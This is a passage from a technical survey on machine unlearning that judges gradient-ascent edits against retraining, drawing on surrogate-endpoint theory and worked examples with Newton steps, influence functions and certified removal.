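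Wen and colleagues chose to change the doctor's belief about the pain, not the pain itself. A doctor can prescribe as if a patient had no pain, but it isn't clear what removing the pain would involve. Researchers might remove it in several ways, each with its own effect on survival.

### Many ways to reach the same loss

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show how this problem can arise even for a variable that looks precise. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is medium when one kind is high and the other low. The risk of heart disease depends on which is which:

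| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

With the proportions Spirtes and Scheines assume, 48% of the population has heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could reduce this to 10% or raise it to 80%. A randomized trial of one drug would find one of these numbers but not reveal the other. They consider it misleading to report a single number in such a case, and think researchers should report the whole range or say that they can't tell.

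This would also spoil the diet experiment. If a diet changes the balance of LDL and HDL, it affects heart disease by a route that does not pass through total cholesterol, so condition (i) fails. The researchers might notice the problem if two diets led to the same total cholesterol but different rates of heart disease.

Setting every weight to an exact value is unambiguous. But people usually describe an edit by its effect on the loss, for instance as raising the forget-set loss to a certain level. That description is ambiguous because many different settings of the weights give the same loss, just as different combinations of LDL and HDL can give the same total cholesterol.

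Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its score for correct answers is $a + b$ on questions about Montenegro and $b$ on questions about the other authors. A higher score means a lower loss. Both weights start at 2, so the scores are 4 and 2. Retraining without her pairs would give $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, for scores of 2 and 2. Because the loss on her pairs depends only on the sum, its gradient is the same for both weights, and gradient ascent lowers them equally. When her score reaches 2, both weights are 1. The forget-set loss now matches the retrained model's, but the score for the other authors has fallen to 1. An edit that changed only $a$ could have matched the retrained model on both scores.

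An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite effect on some outcomes. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines let the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, so every way of reaching the medium level gives a risk of 0.3. The effect on another disease, which only HDL causes, still varies with the method. In the toy model, fixing the forget-set loss determines the answer about Montenegro but not the answers about everyone else.

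This suggests a test that takes little compute. A researcher can run gradient ascent several times with different learning rates or on different layers, stop each run at the same forget-set loss, and compare the behaviour of interest. If the results differ, that level of loss does not determine the behaviour. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs may share the same error, as they would if each one lowered $b$.

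### Forget-set loss as a surrogate outcome

A surrogate experiment changes one variable in place of another, while a surrogate outcome is something researchers measure in place of what they care about. Cholesterol is also a standard example of a surrogate outcome. *Causality, mediation and time* describes how trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs often measure cholesterol because waiting for heart attacks would require large, long studies. People who use gradient ascent often treat high forget-set loss similarly, as a sign that the model has become like one that never saw the forget set.

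Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the classic criterion for when such a substitution is safe. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate $S$, it should have no effect on the true outcome $Y$, and the reverse. In practice this mainly requires that, among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on which treatment $T$ they had:

$$Y \perp T \mid S$$

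The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Smoking histories might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons but would be useless in a trial of a drug that prevents cancer in smokers.

Forget-set loss may likewise be a useful measure for comparing retrained models but not for judging a model edited by gradient ascent. Among models retrained with different fractions of the forget set left out, a higher forget-set loss probably does indicate that a model saw less of the forget set. But gradient ascent acts on the loss itself, so it can raise the loss without making the rest of the model resemble one that never saw the data.

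Yang and Yeung provide a fairly direct test. They compared gradient ascent and a related method with methods that steer a model back towards its state before it learned the facts. Among edited models with similar forget-set loss, those from the first two methods were about twice as far from the retrained reference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence on the questions used in training. The treatment (the editing method) still mattered when the surrogate (forget-set loss) was held fixed, so forget-set loss failed Prentice's criterion. The difference remained after a search over 32 settings, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation.

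A bad surrogate can even be wrong about whether a treatment helps or harms. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with death from heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased these deaths.

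*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for detecting this danger. All three apply to gradient ascent.

Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Ascent can, because it changes weights that also affect retained examples.

Confounding could explain the association between the surrogate (loss on the forget set) and the outcome (resemblance to the reference). Ordinarily trained models that never saw the forget set have a high loss on it and also resemble the reference. The missing data causes both, so raising the loss would not necessarily create the resemblance. Randomizing the treatment would not remove this problem, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes for clinical trials.

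A treatment may change the surrogate in some individuals while the surrogate affects the outcome in others. For example, gradient ascent may greatly raise the loss on a standard software licence, which the reference model would still predict well from other copies, and barely raise it on a private address that the reference model would not know. The average loss would then rise mostly because of the licence, although it was the loss on the address that needed to rise.

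*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. One is that a higher value of the surrogate always makes a good outcome more likely, which can't hold for forget-set loss over its whole range. Raising the loss may bring the edited model closer to the reference until their losses match, but raising it further moves the two apart on the forget set. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, gradient ascent raised the loss far past that point.

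Prentice's criterion has had limited practical use in medicine, according to the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. Checking it directly requires data on the true outcome, which researchers use the surrogate to avoid collecting. For unlearning, the corresponding data comes from retrained models. Researchers can retrain small models to learn when forget-set loss is a good guide to the result of retraining, but applying those findings to a large model assumes that the relationship stays the same.

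### Conditions for an edit

For an edited model to show what the retrained reference would do, six conditions have to hold.

1. The researcher fixes the counterfactual in advance, including the training procedure, what replaces the forget set if anything does, whether the question concerns one run or the average over runs, and the behaviour $Y$.

2. The forget set affects $Y$ only through the weights that the edit can change. If a document store or another component also holds the data, someone has to remove it there too.

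3. Any two training histories that give the edit the same inputs also lead to the same retrained behaviour. For a local edit, which uses only gradients on the forget set, the one-weight model breaks this condition. Adding the number of training examples to the inputs repairs it.

4. The edit turns those inputs into weights $w'$ that behave as retraining would have made the model behave:

$$P(y \mid do(w')) = \sum_w P(w \mid do(R))\, P(y \mid do(w))$$

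The edited weights need not equal any retrained weights, as long as the edited model matches the retrained one on every behaviour the question covers. If the question is only how a few datasets rank, it is enough that any mismatch doesn't change the ranking.

5. Choices that the description of the edit leaves open, such as the learning rate, the layers and the number of steps, either make no difference to $Y$ or follow from knowledge of how training works.

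6. If the forget-set loss decides when the edit stops, the target is the reference's loss on each example, and models that reach this target by ascent behave the same as models that reach it by retraining. Yang and Yeung prove, under assumptions of their own, that reliably choosing a good edited model without the reference is possible only if other measurements determine the reference's forget-set loss.

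## Solvable models: when the edit equals retraining

A few models are simple enough that we can calculate the retrained weights on paper and compare them with the result of gradient ascent. The simplest, such as linear regression with squared error, have a quadratic loss, which forms a bowl with the same curvature everywhere. In these models, a gradient-ascent edit can produce exactly the retrained weights, but only if its direction and length are both right.

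### The formula for a quadratic loss

Let $L_F$ and $L_R$ be the losses summed over the forget set and the retain set. Training on everything ends at weights $\theta$ where the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L_R(\theta) + \nabla L_F(\theta) = 0$$

At a minimum of the full training loss, if the forget-set gradient $\nabla L_F(\theta)$ is $g$, the retain-set gradient must be $-g$. The main attraction of a local edit is that we can therefore compute the retain-set gradient from the forgotten examples alone.

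Retraining ends at weights $\theta_R$ where the retain-set gradient is zero. With a quadratic loss, the gradient changes at a constant rate as the weights move, and that rate is the retain-set Hessian $H_R$. So

$$0 = \nabla L_R(\theta_R) = -g + H_R(\theta_R - \theta), \qquad \theta_R = \theta + H_R^{-1} g$$

Gradient ascent computes $\theta + \eta g$ instead. It multiplies $g$ by a chosen learning rate $\eta$, whereas retraining in effect divides $g$ by the curvature of the retained loss, $H_R$. The retraining formula requires $H_R$ to be invertible, which it often isn't in overparameterized models.

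The exact version of the edit is a Newton step. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the step's error depends only on third and higher derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a quadratic.

A model with one weight predicts $\theta x$ and is trained with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$ on three points $(x, y)$: (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 8). The weight that minimizes the total loss is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, which is 19/6, or about 3.167. Without the third point, it is 3/2, or 1.5.

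At a weight of 3.167, the model predicts 6.333 for the third point, so $g = (6.333 - 8) \times 2 = -3.333$. The curvature of the retained loss is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and the formula gives $3.167 - 3.333/2 = 1.5$. One ascent step with a learning rate of 0.5 is the same calculation, so it gives exactly the retrained weight.

A second step with the same step size overshoots to −3.5, and a third goes to −18.5. Each step triples the distance from $\theta = 4$, where the model would fit the forgotten point perfectly. The forgotten point's loss gives no indication that the ascent should stop at 1.5.

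### A step in the wrong direction

With two weights, the edit's direction can also be wrong. Suppose the model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with the same squared loss. The retain set has inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with $y = 0$, and the forget set has input (1, 1) with $y = 3$. Training on all three points gives the weights (1.333, 0.333). Retraining without the forget set gives (0, 0), which fits both retained points exactly.

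The forget-set gradient at the finished weights is (−1.333, −1.333), so an ascent step lowers both weights by the same amount. Every later step also changes them equally, because the gradient for this example is always a multiple of its input, (1, 1). The first weight therefore stays 1 above the second, and ascent can't reach (0, 0) with any number of steps or any learning rate.

The retained loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second. The Newton step divides each component of the gradient by the matching curvature, which gives a step of (−1.333, −0.333) and reaches (0, 0).

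Ascent comes closest to the retrained weights at (0.5, −0.5). There the edited model predicts 0 for the forgotten input, as the retrained model does, so the two have the same forget-set loss. But the edited model predicts 0.5 and −1 for the retained inputs, while the retrained model predicts 0 for both.

A single ascent step can still give the right prediction in any one of these cases. It does so with a learning rate of 1 for (1, 0), 0.25 for (0, 2), and 0.625 for (1, 1), but no single learning rate works for all three.

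### The condition on direction and size

One ascent step reaches the retrained weights when $\eta g = H_R^{-1} g$, which is the same as

$$H_R\, g = \frac{1}{\eta}\, g$$

In other words, $g$ must be an eigenvector of the retain-set Hessian, a direction the Hessian stretches or shrinks without turning. The learning rate must be one divided by the curvature in that direction.

In a model with one weight, a gradient-ascent edit moves along the same line as retraining, so only the size of the change can be wrong. In the averaging model of the first section, each retained example adds a curvature of 1, so the right learning rate was $1/(n-1)$. In the two-weight example, the curvatures are 1 and 4, so the gradient points in a different direction from the change that retraining would make. If the second retained input were (0, 1) instead of (0, 2), both curvatures would be 1 and one ascent step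 with a learning rate of 1 would reach (0, 0).

Taking more ascent steps doesn't supply the curvature of the retained examples, which the formula needs. Each new gradient differs from $g$ by the forget-set Hessian times the displacement so far, so a longer ascent brings in the curvature of the forgotten examples instead.

The Newton step is not always practical because the Hessian can be very large. For a model with 7 billion weights, such as the larger one in the TOFU experiments, it has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Computing the Hessian also requires the retain set, or a summary of it saved earlier, so the Newton step is not a local edit.

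### Influence functions and why they undershoot

An influence function also corrects for curvature, but it uses the Hessian of the full training loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) took the method from statistics and used it to estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a training point.

To derive it, reduce the weight of the forget set in the loss gradually, from 1 to 0. Let $\theta(\epsilon)$ be the weights that minimize $L_R + (1-\epsilon) L_F$. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model and at $\epsilon = 1$ it is the retrained one. At every value in between, the gradient is zero:

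$$\nabla L_R(\theta(\epsilon)) + (1-\epsilon)\,\nabla L_F(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\big[H_R + (1-\epsilon) H_F\big]\,\theta'(\epsilon) = \nabla L_F(\theta(\epsilon))$$

At the start, the bracket is the full Hessian $H = H_R + H_F$, so the weights begin to move at the rate $H^{-1} g$. The influence function assumes that they continue at this rate all the way:

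$$\theta_R \approx \theta + H^{-1} g$$

This derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that training has reached the minimum (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*). A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction, so each value of $\epsilon$ has exactly one best model.

In the one-weight example the full curvature is 6, so the estimate is $3.167 - 3.333/6 = 2.611$, which covers a third of the distance to 1.5. When a fraction $\epsilon$ of the third point has been removed, the best weight is $(19 - 16\epsilon)/(6 - 4\epsilon)$. Its slope is −0.556 at the start and −5 at the end, so the first half of the removal moves the weight only to 2.75 and the second half moves it to 1.5. The slope steepens because removing the point reduces the curvature and makes the model fit the point worse, which increases the point's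 gradient.

The influence function undershoots because it still counts the curvature of the point being removed, which here is 4 of the 6 units. Statisticians call this share the point's leverage, $h$. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) multiplies the estimated change by $1/(1-h)$, which turns it into the Newton step for removing that one point. With $h = 4/6$ the factor is 3, which raises the estimate from 0.556 to the full 1.667.

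The two-weight example has a leverage of 5/9. The influence estimate goes in exactly the right direction there but covers only four ninths of the distance:

| Method | One-weight example | Two-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.167 | (1.333, 0.333) |
| One ascent step, learning rate 0.5 | 1.5 | (0.667, −0.333) |
| Influence function | 2.611 | (0.741, 0.185) |
| Newton step | 1.5 | (0, 0) |
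| Retraining | 1.5 | (0, 0) |

For a single forgotten example in linear regression, the influence-function edit always moves the parameters in the same direction as retraining, and plain gradient ascent usually does not. Both can move them by the wrong amount.

This matters less when there are more examples for each weight. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of weights, so with 55,000 examples and a few hundred weights the average leverage is below 1%. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, then removed influential images one at a time and retrained each time. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image matched closely.

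The effect of removing a group of training examples is harder to approximate than the effect of removing one. Koh and colleagues removed groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, chosen to be similar or influential so that the approximation would do badly. The influence function mostly underestimated the effect, sometimes by a lot, but its ranking of the groups had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ranking. They also constructed cases where this agreement breaks down, so it isn't guaranteed for other datasets.

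Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same undershoot in classifiers for images, sound and email. One image classifier had 2,048 features but only 1,800 training images. For that classifier, the influence function was accurate only with a heavy penalty on large weights, which adds curvature that removing an example doesn't change. The rescaled version remained accurate with a light penalty.

### Adding back the steps of training

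The formulas so far describe where training ends and ignore how it got there. The first section introduced the other approach, in which Thudi and colleagues write out the training steps in *Unrolling SGD*. For $t$ steps their expansion is

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \nabla L(w_0; z_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

The terms $f(i)$ collect the effects of curvature. Single-gradient unlearning reverses an example's part in the first sum and ignores the second. If the example $x^*$ appeared once in each of $m$ passes, in batches of size $b$, the edit adds

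$$\frac{\eta m}{b}\, \nabla L(w_0; x^*)$$

to the finished weights.

In the one-weight example, the edit matches retraining exactly if training is a single step from 0 on all three points, with their losses summed and a learning rate of 0.1. That step takes the weight to 1.9 with the third point and to 0.3 without it. The third point's gradient at the start is −16, so adding a tenth of it to the trained weight gives $1.9 - 1.6 = 0.3$.

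After two steps the original weight is 2.66 and the retrained one is 0.54. Adding back two starting gradients gives $2.66 - 3.2 = -0.54$. The edit now overshoots because the third point's second gradient was much smaller than its first, and because the retained points' gradients had already begun to offset the first step. With more passes the correction keeps growing, although the trained weight has almost stopped moving.

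Thudi and colleagues estimate the error from the neglected terms without retraining. Their "unlearning error" is

$$e = \eta^2\, \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert}{t}\, \sigma_{\text{avg}}\, \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average, over training, of the largest curvature. They compared it with the actual distance between edited and retrained weights, using an image classifier and removing the first batch of a training run. As the run got longer, both grew, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.97 in two experiments. These experiments used the gradient at the finished weights, not the starting weights as in the derivation. The correlations show that the estimate tracks the error, but they don't show that the edit removes most of the batch's effect.

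The same analysis suggests a way to train models to be easier to edit. Thudi and colleagues added a penalty on widely spread output scores, which keeps the weights closer to where they started. For a small language model that classifies film reviews, one penalty setting cut the distance between edited and retrained weights from 4.35 to 0.57 and left accuracy at about 92%. For image classifiers, penalties strong enough to cut the estimated error sharply also made the models much less accurate.

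Another option is to keep the curvature terms. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, follow the gap between the original run and a run without the example. At each step the gap $\Delta_t$ changes approximately as

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, \nabla L_F(w_t)$$

with the last term present only when the forgotten example is in the batch. The identity matrix $I$ carries the old gap forward and $\eta H_t$ shrinks it, as the other examples correct part of the disturbance. In the one-weight example, with the retained curvature of 2 for $H_t$, the gap is −1.6 after one step and $0.8 \times (-1.6) - 0.84 = -2.12$ after two. Adding it to 2.66 gives 0.54, the correct answer.

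If training continues until the gap stops changing, then $\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t$, which gives the exact formula again, $\Delta = H_R^{-1} g$. So the inverse Hessian reflects the sum of the retained examples' corrections over a long training run, and a few ascent steps at the end leave those corrections out.

Qiao and colleagues calculate a correction for every training example in advance, so deleting an example later takes one addition and a few milliseconds. But each correction is as large as the model, so handling the 4,000 pairs in TOFU would require storing the equivalent of 4,000 extra models.

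### Certified removal

A company that deletes someone's data may need to guarantee that no trace remains, and even a very small error can leave one. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each training input activates only its own weight. With a penalty on large weights, a weight is non-zero only if its example was in the data. An edit that shrinks the weight almost to zero produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was in the data.

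They therefore define $\epsilon$-certified removal by comparing probabilities instead of distances. This is the second section's condition on distributions of models, with $\delta = 0$.

This edit is a Newton step that uses the retain-set Hessian. For linear regression, it reaches the retrained weights exactly, so the guarantee holds with $\epsilon = 0$ and needs no added randomness.

Logistic regression leaves a small error because its curvature changes as the weights move. An example that the model classifies with 50% confidence contributes a curvature proportional to $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and one with 90% confidence contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Guo and colleagues measure the error by the retain-set gradient at the edited weights, which would be zero at the true minimum. If the inputs have length at most 1, they prove that this leftover gradient is at most

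$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The bound can be very loose. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and 10,001 examples it is 100, although the leftover gradient can't exceed 2 even before the edit. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the data at hand, which was several orders of magnitude tighter in their tests.

Later work explains why Newton steps are so much more accurate than the older bounds suggest. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, show that the step lands close to a local minimum of the retained loss if that loss is well behaved near the step, even if it isn't at every setting of the weights. If the loss is convex, that minimum is the only one and therefore the retrained model, but otherwise retraining might have ended in a different minimum.

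They also calculate that in logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs and $d$ features, removing $k$ random examples out of $n$ leaves a Newton error of order $kd/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is roughly ten for one removed example and 100 features.

Guo and colleagues hide the remaining error by adding a random linear term to the loss before the original training, which masks any trace of the deleted data in the leftover gradient. This changes the counterfactual slightly, since the reference is now a model trained with the same kind of random term. Each deletion uses up part of a fixed error budget, and when the budget runs out the company has to retrain.

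This method allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining on a million photographs of scenes, with features from a network trained on public data. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits had the largest effect on the weights and were the hardest to remove.

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that one Newton step is not enough to remove even a single example when the number of features grows with the number of examples. For $m$ examples removed out of $n$, the noise needed is of order $(m^3/n)^{1/2}$ after one step and $m^3/n$ after two. For one example removed out of 10,000, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. The noise needed after one step damages parts of the model that should stay intact.

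Stopping training early adds another error, even when the loss is quadratic. The derivation assumed that the forget-set and retain-set gradients cancel at the finished weights. If they don't, the retain-set gradient after the Newton step equals the full gradient that remained when training stopped. Suppose training in the one-weight example stops at 3 instead of 3.167. The forget-set gradient is then −4, and the step lands on 1 instead of 1.5, so an error of 0.167 in the trained weight becomes an error of 0.5 in the edited weight. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports that a leftover gradient of this kind stayed above zero even in long training runs, so certification still required noise.

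Guo and colleagues cover only convex losses. They suggest that extending the method to other losses might require showing that removing an example doesn't move the model out of its local minimum.

### One ascent step in a two-layer network

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that plain gradient ascent, without a Hessian, can succeed in a simple neural network. The network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Its neurons are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts only the first layer.

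Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its weights larger, so it never reaches a minimum. But the direction of the weights settles down. Earlier theorems show that it approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12 \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(\theta, x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

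where $N$ is the network's output. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The quantity $y_i N(\theta, x_i)$ is the margin, which measures how firmly the network puts an example in the correct class. A solution has the form

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla N(\theta, x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

So the weights are a sum with one term for each training example. An ascent step on an example moves the weights in the direction opposite to that example's term. The step deletes the term exactly if its size is $-\lambda_l / \ell'$, where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss at the forgotten example's margin.

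Deleting the term can differ slightly from retraining, because the other terms might have had different sizes without it. Melamed and colleagues therefore require the inputs to have lengths close to 1 and to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. Removing one example then barely changes the margins of the others. For linear models, they prove that every $\lambda_i$ is close to $1/\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, so the right step size hardly depends on the retain set. The near-orthogonality assumption supplies the information that a local edit lacked in the earlier examples.

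They call an edit successful if the edited weights point in nearly the same direction as some approximate KKT solution for the retain set. The parameters $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how far that solution may violate the KKT conditions. The cosine of the angle between the edited weights and the solution must be at least $1 - \tau$. Scale doesn't matter, because multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number leaves every classification unchanged.

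A linear model has a unique exact solution, so the edit succeeds if it is close to the retrained direction. A neural network can have several solutions, and retraining might reach a different one from the one near the edited model. Melamed and colleagues therefore describe their criterion as a necessary condition for unlearning. An edited network that meets it resembles a model that satisfies the conditions for training on the retain set, but training might not have produced that model.

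The cosine is also a weak test when the forget set is small. If the weights are a sum of 100 orthogonal terms of equal size and one is to be deleted, the unedited model already has a cosine of 0.995 with the correct result. The theorem for networks sets $\tau = 82\epsilon_d/m$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $\epsilon_d$, at most 0.01, controls how much they may overlap. With 100 examples and the largest permitted overlap, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.992, which is lower than the unedited model's 0.995 in the example above. The guarantee becomes stronger as the overlap shrinks, and the actual edit may do much better.

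The proof is harder for networks because even a small change in the weights can switch a neuron on or off for a retained example, which abruptly changes that example's gradient. Melamed and colleagues construct a slightly corrected set of weights that leaves every neuron on or off as it was for each retained example. They show that these corrected weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions and that the ascent step lands close to the corrected weights.

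This requires the inputs to overlap very little. With $n$ neurons, the inner product of any two inputs can be at most $\epsilon_d/(4mn)$. For 10 examples and 100 neurons, the limit is 0.0000025, and random Gaussian inputs would need about 160 billion dimensions for a typical inner product to be that small. This limit is enough for the proof but may be far stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the theorem's step size worked well, and step sizes far from it gave a worse fit to the KKT conditions. But real training examples often have a lot in common, like the 20 TOFU questions about one author.

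The step size needed to delete the example's term also depends on how long training lasted. With the logistic loss, $\lambda_l = 1$ and a margin of 1, it is about 3.7. If further training makes all the weights ten times as large, the margin becomes 10 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the required step size rises to about 220,000. An ordinary learning rate would leave the example's contribution almost unchanged.

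Melamed and colleagues extend the result to larger forget sets by adding the gradients of all the forgotten examples in one step. Each gradient has a coefficient that matches the size of that example's term. The usual gradient-ascent edit applies the same learning rate to every example in a batch, which is right only if the required coefficients are equal.

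## Proofs of failure in nonlinear models

With a quadratic loss, one Newton step reaches the retrained weights however many examples it removes. Most losses aren't quadratic, and their curvature changes as the weights move, so a step calculated at the trained weights becomes less accurate as the forget set grows. For some simple nonlinear models, researchers have proved that gradient ascent can move away from the retrained model starting with the first step, and that matching the retrained model can require a feature the original model never learned.

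### Larger groups and changing curvature

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, every training example has the loss $e^{-w}$, and training adds a penalty of $\tfrac12 w^2$ to the total. Training on $n$ examples ends where $w = n e^{-w}$, or $w e^w = n$. The solution is $w = W(n)$, where $W$ is the Lambert W function. It rises with $n$, from 0.567 for one example to 1.746 for ten.

The starting model in the table is trained on ten examples, and one, five or nine of them are then removed. The learning rate for the single ascent step, 0.381, is exactly right for removing one example.

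| Examples removed | Retraining | Ascent step | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.679 | 1.679 | 1.682 | 1.678 |
| 5 | 1.327 | 1.413 | 1.428 | 1.279 |
| 9 | 0.567 | 1.147 | 1.173 | 0.408 |

The ascent step and the influence function move the weight in proportion to the number of examples removed. Retraining moves it by more than that, so with nine examples removed, both methods move it only about half as far as retraining does. The Newton step moves it too far because it uses a curvature of 0.175 for each remaining example. That is the value at the original weight, but the curvature rises to 0.567 at the retrained weight.

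Rubinstein and Hopkins express the Newton step's error in terms of the gradient that remains on the retain set after the step. This gradient equals the average change in curvature along the step, multiplied by the step. Removing a larger group makes the step longer, and the curvature can change more over a longer step, so the error can grow roughly with the square of the group's size. In the table, removing five examples instead of one makes the Newton step's error 34 times as large.

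In the previous section's example of logistic regression with $d$ features, the error for a random group of $k$ examples grew only in proportion to $k$. They show that the error for the worst choice of $k$ examples out of $n$ is of order $(k^2 + kd)/n^2$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Once $k$ is well above $d$, doubling the size of such a group roughly quadruples the error. Both results assume that $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, so with a million training examples, the results cover groups of well under a thousand.

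### Random forget sets

All these methods at least move the weight in the right direction, and the remaining problem is how far to go. For a forget set chosen at random, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a partial answer. The retrained reference has never seen the forgotten examples, and nothing distinguishes them from the test data, so it should do about as well on them as on fresh test examples. Their Lemma 1 makes this precise. If $\mathrm{Acc}_F$ is the reference's accuracy on the forget set and $\mathrm{Acc}_T$ its accuracy on fresh data, then

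$$\Pr\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2|F|\epsilon^2)$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws can stray from its expected value.

Suppose the reference gets 90% of fresh examples right and the forget set has 1,000 examples. Then the chance that its accuracy on the forget set falls outside 85% to 95% is at most 1.4%. The original model may get all 1,000 right because it trained on them. A faithful edit would lower its accuracy on them to about 90% and stop. If ascent continues until the model gets most of these examples wrong, the edited model no longer resembles anything retraining would produce.

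The lemma requires a uniformly random forget set, a reference model trained without that set, and test data from the same distribution as the training data. Deletion requests often break the first condition. The TOFU forget sets contain every question about certain authors, and a model retrained without them should do much worse on those questions than on questions about the authors who remain in its training data. The bound is also weak for small forget sets. With ten forgotten examples, it gives no information about gaps of less than about 19 percentage points.

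Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also conclude that making a model worse on a random forget set inevitably harms its performance on test data. The lemma doesn't establish this, because it covers models that don't depend on the forget set, and an edited model does. A network with enough free weights could in principle learn wrong answers to the forgotten examples and still answer fresh ones correctly. Such a network would differ from the reference, but the difference wouldn't show up in its test performance.

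Gradient ascent doesn't always overshoot. Melamed and colleagues study data that form two opposite clusters in a very high-dimensional space, and prove that a two-layer network edited with the right step size still classifies new examples correctly with high probability. Their step only removes one example's contribution to the weights, and is not meant to make the model fail on that example.

### Correlated examples in logistic regression

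Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that descent-ascent, which combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, can have its minimum on the wrong side of the original model. Stopping early can't help in that case, because even the first step moves away from the model retrained on the retain set alone.

Their model is logistic regression with the exponential loss $e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle}$ instead of the usual logistic loss, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. In the simplest version, each example has one active feature, and every example with feature $j$ pushes the weight $w_j$ upwards equally hard. Forgotten and retained examples with the same feature are therefore perfectly correlated. Let $|R_j|$ be the number of retained examples with feature $j$ and $\alpha|R_j|$ the number of forgotten ones. Descent-ascent minimizes the average loss on the retain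 set minus the average loss on the forget set, plus the penalty.

Setting the gradients to zero gives equations of the form $w e^w = z$, as in the one-weight model above. The original model, the reference and the descent-ascent solution are

$$\begin{aligned}
w_j^{D} &= W\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,|R_j|}{\lambda |D|}\right) \\
w_j^{R} &= W\!\left(\frac{|R_j|}{\lambda |R|}\right) \\
w_j^{DA} &= W\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha |R|/|F|)\,|R_j|}{\lambda |R|}\right)
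\end{aligned}$$

Because $W$ rises with its argument, comparing the arguments shows the order of the weights. The original weight lies between the other two when

$$\frac{|F|^2}{|R|\,(|F|+|D|)} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{|F|}{|R|}$$

The main text of the paper gives only the upper limit, but the proof needs both.

For example, suppose the retain set has 900 examples, the forget set has 100, and 100 of the retained examples have a given feature. The condition holds if between 2 and 11 of the forgotten examples also have this feature. With 5 of them and $\lambda = 0.01$, the original weight is 1.777. Retraining raises it to 1.813, while descent-ascent lowers it to 1.443, about ten times as far from the retrained weight as the original was.

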